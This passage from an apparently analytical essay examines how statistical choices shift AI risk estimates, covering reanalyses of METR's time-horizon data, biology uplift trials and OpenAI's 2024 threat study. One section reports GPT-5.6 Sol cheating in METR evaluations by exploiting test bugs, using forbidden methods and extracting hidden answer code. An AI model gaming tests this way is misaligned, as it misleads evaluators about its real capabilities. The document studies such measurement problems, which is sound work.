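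Katrin Auspurg, the sociologist who had reanalysed the red-card data with Brüderl, objected in a letter to the journal. She reanalysed the data and argued that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions, according to *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a summary by her research group at Munich, Quantitative Social Research. In her view, researchers severely overstate uncertainty when they combine options mechanically and then select models by how well they fit.

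In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered that researchers disagree about what is justified. Scholars of democracy, for instance, use at least three rival indices, and a theory about trade unions might apply to all rich countries or only to Western Europe. Ganslmeier and Vlandas feared that narrowing the set of models beforehand would hide the disagreement that the analysis should reveal. They also pointed out that even in Auspurg's restricted set, more than 65% of the estimates for the link between union membership and social spending were not significant.

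That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an estimate that isn't significant need not contradict one that is. Some options in the original multiverse split the data by period or type of welfare state, which leaves fewer observations and wider margins of error. A link of constant strength could fail to be significant in most small samples. Ganslmeier and Vlandas's finding that many estimates were significant in opposite directions is much harder to explain away, though the mistake that Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated can also produce that pattern.

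Which side is right depends partly on the purpose. Auspurg's approach is better for estimating an AI model's effect on novices, because an analysis that nobody would defend shouldn't affect the estimate. The larger set has some value for estimating how far an analyst with a stake in the result could move it, provided that published studies use the analyses in that set. Researchers sometimes publish specifications that a careful methodologist would reject, and readers believe them.

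### A lean in the list of options

The analyst who lists the specifications can shift the result without cheating in any one of them. Suppose "drop-out" could mean someone who formally withdrew, missed the last session or attended fewer than half the sessions. An analyst who hopes for reassurance runs three versions of counting drop-outs as failures, one for each meaning, but only one version of leaving them out. If the three versions give nearly identical results, the multiverse now has 16 specifications, its median falls from 8 points to 6, and the alarming share falls from 63% to 44%. If an analyst who hopes for alarm did the reverse, the median would rise to 10 points and the alarming share to 81%.

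Both analysts would seem more thorough than the one who ran eight specifications, and in both cases the uplifts still range from 3 to 18 points. Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications should stop analysts from adding duplicates, but someone has to judge what is redundant. The range is harder to change by adding duplicates, although an analyst can still narrow it by omitting an option. If the reassuring analyst leaves the exclusion of drop-outs off the list, the largest uplift is 6 points and the published 3 looks typical.

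Linde and colleagues concede that choosing the "important" decisions gives researchers further freedom, and they recommend preregistering the list of decisions. This prevents an analyst from changing the list after seeing the results, but it doesn't help if the analyst could guess beforehand which options would raise the uplift. That would be easy to guess in the invented trial, since everyone expects weak participants to drop out.

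*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses to explore the impact of* (2025) proposes collecting the options from many researchers, because a lone analyst can still selectively add or omit them. This reduces the influence of any one person's preferences, but not of preferences the group shares. If most people who volunteer for a study of AI risk are worried about AI, their combined list could favor options that make the risk look greater. Using an AI system to list the options instead risks producing too many. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers could use AI-built multiverses to generate many results and pick the one they want.

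Keeping two rival analysts' lists of acceptable specifications separate is more informative than merging them. Simonsohn and colleagues distinguish researchers who accept the same specifications but report different ones from researchers who accept different specifications. For example, a company's analyst and a philanthropy's analyst could each list every specification they would accept. If the lists largely overlap, a gap between their published results comes from which specification each chose to report. If one list always counts drop-outs as failures and the other always leaves them out, the analysts are answering different questions, and more regressions won't settle which question a regulator should ask.

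## Time-horizon data under other statistical models

METR publishes the records of passes and failures behind its time horizons, so anyone can reanalyze them under other specifications. METR staff, two Berkeley statisticians and several writers on online forums have done so. Together their results are probably the best-documented multiverse in research on AI risk. It is fairly easy to decide in advance which results count as more alarming, because a system that can finish longer tasks is more worrying.

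### From passes and failures to hours

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks each answer. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Each AI system tries each task several times.

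In March 2026 METR published a note in which the statistician Alexander Barry set out the formula that turns these records into a time horizon, and tested how far the answer depends on it. The formula gives the probability *p* that a system completes a task of length *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

A computer finds the values of *h* and β that best fit each system's record. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, $e^{\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}$ must equal 4, which gives

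$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.59. With those values the formula predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 91% of 15-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. A writer could quote 12 hours to alarm readers or 70 minutes to reassure them, and both numbers would come from the same fit.

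### How better results can lower the horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong system passes most of the tasks in the suite, so most of the data lie to the left of the point where its curve crosses 50%, and a flatter curve through those data crosses further to the right. For a weak system, a flatter curve crosses further to the left. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

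The corrected curve has a related problem with easy tasks. Systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures sharply reduce the fit's log-likelihood if the curve predicted near-certain success. The reduction is 6.9 units for a predicted success rate of 99.9%, against 2.3 units for 90%. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter, which again pushes the 50% crossing towards longer tasks. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

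He then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. One allows a 0.5% chance of failure on even the easiest task, one makes all systems share a single slope, and others use no formula and average success rates over tasks of similar length. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Barry also tested how well the curves predict results on tasks they were not fitted to, by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The curve with a shared slope, one of the simplest alternatives to METR's, had the lowest error on both of his measures. It puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at roughly 8.4 hours, while METR's headline estimate of 12 hours comes from a curve that predicts slightly worse.

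### Public tasks and unreliable stopwatches

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. For most systems, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a small public set of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had never completed.

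Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of the same type, where the goal is to make something run faster or score higher. Barry concluded that the scores were probably legitimate and that a few tasks can change the result substantially. An analyst who distrusts company assurances could still defend the lower figure.

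The human times are uncertain too. As of its January release of the suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. Barry calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are likely to be ones whose times came out too high by chance. A system that passes a task listed at 20 hours gets too much credit if the task really takes 8.

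Capping every task at eight hours lowers the recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Barry also added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. He warned against relying on that figure, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

In January 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the original work's main authors, listed some alternatives that would raise the 50% figure. METR ignores people who failed a task when it calculates the task's length. Treating their attempts as evidence that the task takes longer would raise the estimated task lengths, and so the horizons. Using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. But timing the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would lower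 the estimated task lengths.

The table gives the direction of each choice for recent systems.

| Change to METR's method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty (done in March 2026) | Down by up to 20% | Up |
| Use a different success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Use private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, small changes for most others | Mostly down |
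| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Little change |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Down about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | Up about 20% (possibly 0–50%) |
| Count failed human attempts | Up | Up |
| Use the ordinary average of human times | Up, by up to about 25% | Up, by up to about 25% |
| Time faster engineers | Down | Down |

### Sixteen estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

Barry published enough combinations to build a small multiverse for one system. Four success curves, two sets of tasks, and human times with or without the noise correction make 16 specifications. The table gives the 50% horizon in hours. Some of the uncorrected figures are calculated from the percentage changes he published, so they may be off by about a tenth of an hour.

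| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| With a 0.5% failure rate on easy tasks | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| With one slope for all systems | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve (borrowed from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The published 12.0 is the highest of the 16, and the median is about 7.1. On the previous section's scale, where 0 is the most reassuring specification and 1 the most alarming, the published figure is 0.97. It would still be the highest if we excluded the private-task columns because Opus 4.6's scores come from the public tasks.

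METR's published 80% horizon of 70 minutes is the second lowest among the eight specifications that use all the tasks, the highest of which gives about 96 minutes. The specifications that use only the private tasks give 51 to 71 minutes, so the published figure is near the middle of all 16. The usual summary, that METR's 50% figures are high and its 80% figures low, therefore holds for the choice of curve and the treatment of noise, but the part about the 80% figures depends on including the public tasks.

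The published figure's position of 0.97 is unlikely to reflect a lean toward alarm, because METR settled on its curve in 2025, when the best system had a 50% horizon of about an hour and these choices mattered much less. Barry found that noise in the task lengths made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon of any system before Opus 4.5, and that changing the easy tasks substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. The published figure rose to near the top of its multiverse because AI systems improved until they could complete nearly all the tasks in the suite, and the tasks no longer showed where the curve should cross 50%.

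The 16 estimates span a factor of 2.3. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction and contain most of the alternative estimates. These intervals mostly reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice about the curve. But most of the alternatives Barry tried lie below the published figure, so that figure is not the centre of the plausible range.

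### The start date of the trend

Many people care more about how fast horizons grow than about any one system's horizon. In its January release, METR (2026) gave the doubling time for three starting points, under both its old suite of 170 tasks and its new suite of 228. The last column converts the new suite's doubling times into growth per year.

| Trend since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
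|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(For the 2019 row, METR kept the old estimates of the three earliest systems, because it had not retested them.)

The start date can matter more than any statistical refinement. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in that release, so reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about five more doublings, or 2.7 years at the slowest of the three rates and 1.2 years at the fastest. Both start dates are defensible. The trend since 2019 rests on more systems and covers several generations of technology. The trend since 2024 rests on few systems, but it is a better guide to the current pace if something changed around then.

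Readers have tended to pick up the faster rates. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, said in its title that horizons were growing tenfold a year, against 3.3-fold under the old estimate, though its writer expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) said the original plot had shown a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months. But Kwa, a METR author, called the long-run trend the most important thing to estimate. That trend, one doubling every six or seven months, is the most reassuring of the three rates.

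Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, though METR had not intended this. With the new suite, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which it had added without rigid selection criteria. The 89-day doubling time also predates the March correction, which lowered the horizons of strong systems and raised those of weak ones, so the corrected figure is probably a little longer.

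### Refits by outsiders

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length. They refitted METR's data on 26 AI systems, using one flexible curve for all the systems to relate human time to difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for these systems than one that takes two minutes.

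A system whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The statisticians' fits predicted unseen tasks better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual systems the margin of error was too wide to confirm an improvement. The estimates changed most for six systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the new curves are nearly the same as the old ones, and the exponential growth remains.

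They also found that repeated attempts at a task add little information. METR's approach treats each attempt as independent. If that were right, a system's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. Adding attempts at each task will therefore do little to narrow the intervals, which requires adding more tasks.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, made that complaint more bluntly. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading systems advanced during 2025. Because the task descriptions were public, a company could raise its system's horizon substantially by training on a few similar tasks. The writer also suspected that the steady exponential trend came from the logistic curve itself, and reproduced the trend using only each system's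 overall success rate.

Two commenters partly answered this. A METR employee, speaking for himself, fitted a deliberately crude alternative to the logistic curve and still got exponential growth. Another commenter used an AI system to redo a related chart of task length against average success without the very short tasks. The slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell from 0.83 to 0.51. So the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, but the writer's point about the small number of long tasks still holds.

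Jonas Moss, whose critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, fitted four models to METR's newer data, in which AI ability rises over time in a straight line, along a quadratic curve, along a power law, or toward a ceiling. All four predicted the tasks about equally well, with the same average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts differ widely, so forecasts from these data depend heavily on which shape is chosen. METR says that an exponential trend fits far better than a linear or a hyperbolic one, but that comparison covered systems from 2019 to March 2025 and tested different shapes. When a METR researcher pointed out that Moss had left out the earliest systems, Moss added them, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

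Moss also questioned what an 80% horizon means, because tasks of the same length differ enormously in difficulty for AI. He estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. If the horizon is the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty, he put it at about 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it is the length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time on randomly chosen tasks, he put it at under a minute, because the hard tasks lower the success rate. METR had reported about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model of this kind, fitted to the same data, gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He suggested that Moss's lower figure came from including tasks with only estimated lengths.

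### Comparing AI with the people who were timed

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argued for a more alarming reading. People also fail long tasks more often than short ones, so its writer thought it unfair to require a fixed 50% from AI. The post defines the horizon as the length at which an AI system's success rate falls to that of the people METR hired. If each success curve is written as a straight line in log odds, $a + b\log_2 t$, the two lines cross at the horizon *H*:

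$$\log_2 H = \frac{a_{AI}-a_{human}}{b_{human}-b_{AI}}$$

Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, was more reliable than the hired people on tasks up to about 4.5 hours.

The formula's weakness is its denominator, the gap between the human and AI slopes. For Opus 4.5 the slopes were −0.38 for humans and −0.40 for the AI, and the formula gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If that gap of 0.02 had been twice as wide, with the same numerator, the horizon would have been about 15 months. The writer warned against taking the 845,000-year figure literally and tried a stronger human standard, assuming that well-motivated people would complete half of METR's 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% that its data imply. Opus 4.5's horizon then dropped to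 36 minutes.

METR itself doubts the human success rates, because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The post is right that METR's fixed 50% does not measure how close AI is to human reliability. But a specification whose result can change from 845,000 years to 36 minutes because of one assumption about human effort shouldn't be used to support a claim about the speed of progress.

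### Runs in which the AI cheated

Before fitting any curve, METR had to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheated, and this choice had the largest effect on a published horizon. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software (METR 2026). Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

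| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The options for treating cheating runs resemble those for treating drop-outs in the invented uplift trial, but here the choice changes the result far more. Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of 2.3 across all the curves, task sets and noise corrections, while Sol's varied by a factor of at least 24 depending on how cheating was treated. Counting a cheating run as a failure measures how often the system does the task as asked, but it may understate what the system could do, because a system that found a short cut might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the runs out avoids assuming that the system would have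 failed, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives credit for tasks that the system didn't do, although someone worried about AI evading controls might find the cheating more alarming than success at the task.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other systems. METR's standard method put Sol at 11.3 hours, slightly below Opus 4.6's 12.0, so someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that progress had stalled. METR's default was the most reassuring of the three options for Sol but the most alarming of 16 for Opus 4.6.

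In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it had already warned that time-horizon values above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, METR (2026) reported a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. The tasks included a contest to train a small language model cheaply and a test of judging arguments.

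In November METR published a new version of the chart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff rated none of the AI-designed evaluations as useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A writer can make the update seem alarming or reassuring by choosing which tasks to lead with. Open-ended tasks also need people to judge the answers, so analysts have to make choices that automatic checks did not require.

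### Whether the direction follows the analyst

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK AI Security Institute, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The rule on employees seems to have been looser at one time. Barnes, who works at METR, wrote in a forum post that it was open to donations from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers, and that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

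AI companies give METR access to their systems and large amounts of free use, and they can affect what it publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about Sol, although METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result. Anthropic could review and edit the summary about Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on it. By the reasoning in the first section, METR's donors might push it toward alarm, while its dependence on companies might push it in either direction.

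| Analyst | Affiliation | Effect on METR's published picture |
|---|---|---|
| Barry | METR | 50% horizons lower, 80% horizons often higher |
| Nguyen and Fithian | University of California, Berkeley | Little change for the strongest systems |
| Moss | None given | Growth may speed up or level off, and 80% horizons are far lower |
| *How to game the METR plot* | None given | Less confidence in the recent trend |
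| *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* | None given | Much faster growth |

Whether a reanalysis raises or lowers METR's estimates does not follow the analyst's affiliation in any simple way. METR's own analyst published most of the choices that lower its headline figure, and the most alarming reanalysis came from outside. The outsiders disagree with one another as much as with METR, but they aren't fully independent of it. Nguyen and Fithian thank Barry and a member of METR's technical staff for discussions, and the writer who thinks METR underestimates had shared a draft with members of AI Futures, a forecasting group. None of the five comes from an AI company, so there is no comparison between a company's analysts and METR's on these same records, which is the comparison that would matter most for a study of funding.

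In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter time horizons than METR's chart. He also argued that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. His argument leans toward reassurance, and it is somewhat more credible because the figures come from companies with an interest in appearing advanced. But the figures cover real work inside companies, while METR measured self-contained tasks, so they can't show that METR analysed its own data wrongly.

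All five reanalyses also start from tasks that METR chose. Kwa explains that METR mostly builds tasks that AI cannot yet do but might manage within one or two years, and that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Refitting the same data cannot reveal bias in the choice of tasks. To check for it, a group with a different funder would have to choose its own tasks and pay people to do them, including long tasks, for which METR mostly has estimated rather than measured completion times.

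## Uplift trials read in more than one way

METR's time-horizon records cover many AI systems and hundreds of tasks. An uplift trial has far fewer observations, so one choice by an analyst can change the result more. In the main result of Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

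The trial was very unlikely to produce a significant result because so few people succeeded. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, more than three times as many as it had, to bring the one-sided P value below 0.05. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

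### Six P values for one task

More than half the participants completed the cell-growing task, so it gives an analyst more successes to compare than the main outcome does. As the first section described, the task's P value fell from 0.059 to 0.025 when the analysis covered only regular attenders. The choice of statistical test matters about as much. Hong and colleagues had registered a z-test, which compares two percentages using an approximation that works well when there are plenty of successes and failures. Because they had so few successes on the main outcome, they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which needs no approximation. They made the change before anyone analysing the data knew which group each participant had been in.

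The switch was sensible for a result based on nine people, but they applied it to every task, including growing cells, where 95 people succeeded. Readers can work out from the published counts what the other tests would have given.

| People analysed | Fisher's test, one-sided (published) | z-test, one-sided | Fisher's test, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 0.059 | 0.042 | about 0.10 |
| 128 regular attenders | 0.025 | 0.016 | about 0.05 |

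The originally registered z-test would have given a significant result across all 153 participants. A common version of that test adds a small correction that makes it more cautious, which raises the P value to 0.059. A writer could defend a P value of 0.016 to alarm readers or 0.10 to reassure them.

Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill. The usual adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold here would be 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. None of the six P values in the table is that low. With the z-test and no correction, the abstract could have reported a significant effect on one task.

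### A model fitted after the null result

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combines all five tasks. It has roughly this form:

$$\text{log odds of success}_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,AI_i + u_i$$

*i* is a person, *j* is a task, *a* is how easy the task is, *u* is the person's general skill, and *AI* is 1 for someone in the AI group and 0 otherwise. *b* is the effect of AI on each task. The model assumes the five values of *b* are related, so if AI seems to help with most tasks, the estimate for a task where it seems to hurt moves towards the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

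The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 1.05, 1.25, 0.85, 1.54 and 1.58 on the five tasks. The model estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79 and the model's estimate was 1.32. The raw ratio counted only the nine people who finished, while the model also used data from everyone who had completed one or two of the tasks.

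This is a reasonable way to analyse a trial with few successes, and Hong and colleagues found that three other Bayesian models gave similar pooled estimates. But it depends on AI having similar effects on different tasks, which the trial gives some reason to doubt. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes on the one task with a ratio below 1, which needed detailed sequence analysis. A simple geometric average of the five ratios is 1.2.

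The model's 85.5% probability that AI helps can also be quoted as evidence for uplift or as a null result. With weak prior assumptions, it is about as strong as a one-sided P value of 0.15, which most journals would treat as no finding. The upper limit of 2.62 is reassuring if the fear was a tenfold uplift. Hong and colleagues said that it excluded larger effects, but they warned against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

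Another analysis they ran after the trial compared how far people in each group got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps across four tasks. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many steps.

The table lists the main choices and the direction in which each moved the results, compared with a plausible alternative.

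| Choice in the trial | Direction |
|---|---|
| Main outcome requires success at three hard tasks | Reassurance |
| People who left count as failures | Reassurance |
| Fisher's test replaces the z-test | Reassurance |
| Models from mid-2025, used for eight weeks | Reassurance |
| One-sided tests | Alarm |
| No correction for several tasks | Alarm |
| Model pooling all tasks, added afterwards | Alarm |
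| AI models with their safety classifiers switched off | Alarm |

The choices may not have balanced out despite the even split, because some mattered more than others. Hong and colleagues also lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original, again before they knew who was in which group, and nobody could have predicted which side that would favour.

### How people described the trial

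Active Site, which ran the trial, published a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that reported no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure but described "a positive trend". Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, put more weight on the null result. In a post for METR (2026), where he works, he wrote that it had surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. He also warned that trials may understate what people could do with more practice, and noted that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

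Part of the surprise came from the internet group. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it, so they misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged once people had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a later trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. On that scale, a ratio of 1.4 would be a small change, whichever analysis produced it.

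*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an outside commentary from the University of Virginia, considered the trial alongside another preprint published that month. It called the two "the most rigorous attempts yet" to test the risk empirically and described their combined findings as nuanced.

### A correction that hid an effect

Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests. OpenAI had done so two years earlier, and people still argue about whether it should have. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described an experiment in which 50 biology experts and 50 students gave written answers to questions about biological threats and did no laboratory work. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers without knowing which participants had used the model.

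Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said neither difference was statistically significant. It added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons.

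The reason for correcting is that more tests produce more false alarms. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and difficulty) for each of five tasks and for both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

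OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction but did not state in the text how many comparisons it corrected for. If it corrected for all 50, the threshold would have been 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. A comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the ordinary threshold of 0.05 would have only about a 27% chance at 0.001.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. In his view, researchers should correct for multiple comparisons when they search through many unrelated ones, but OpenAI was testing one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably unintentional but led OpenAI to under-report the danger.

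He is right about the overall question. To find out whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, one should run a single test on total accuracy, and by OpenAI's own account that test was significant. The correction makes more sense for claims about particular tasks. But choosing accuracy as the single test after seeing the results raises the problem Gelman and Loken described, because completeness, innovation and other measures were also available. Naming one main outcome beforehand would have prevented much of this dispute.

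Marcus's other calculations are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and that five coin flips all come up heads only one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group could have put it ahead on every one. If the five results were perfectly correlated, the chance of leading on all five by luck would be one in two, and the true figure is somewhere between that and one in 32.

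He also calculated that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach that score on one task, where 4 of 25 did so, compared with 1 of 25 in the internet group. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 17% of the time. One more success in the internet group would have halved the ratio.

OpenAI's choices also pushed in both directions.

| Choice in the study | Direction |
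|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction across many comparisons | Reassurance |
| Sessions limited to five hours, with no browsing or data tools for GPT-4 | Reassurance |
| Counting only scores of 8 or more in one analysis | Reassurance, because it discards information |
| One-sided tests | Alarm |
| A special version of GPT-4 for the experts that did not refuse dangerous questions | Alarm |

The experts are also hard to compare with the students, who had the ordinary model and spent time trying to get round its refusals. The experts' larger gain may come from their knowledge, their less restricted model, or both.

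OpenAI itself raised the main objection to its method, which is that most statistical conventions aim to avoid false positives, but in tests for dangerous capabilities a false negative could do far more harm. This is a reason to use a looser threshold, but OpenAI based its headline result on the strict one. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) suggested that OpenAI's conclusion of a mild uplift may have overstated the results. He thought the same of a RAND study with a similar conclusion. That study had only tested people's ability to write a plan.

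Later trials have mostly found more help with questions on a screen than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, but also that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about three and a half. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, which exceeds the ratio of the success rates whenever AI helps. On one benchmark of long written answers, the internet group scored slightly higher than the AI group (0.58 against 0.53). The large overall uplift does not show that Marcus was right about the 2024 data, because the models had improved a great deal since then.

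### Developers who were slower with AI

METR's trial of programmers measured time instead of success, and its result was reassuring for those who fear that AI will speed up its own development. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

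The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, which implies a P value of about 0.03. An interval about an eighth wider would have included zero. The trial had only 16 developers, so the result could depend on how an analyst accounts for differences between them.

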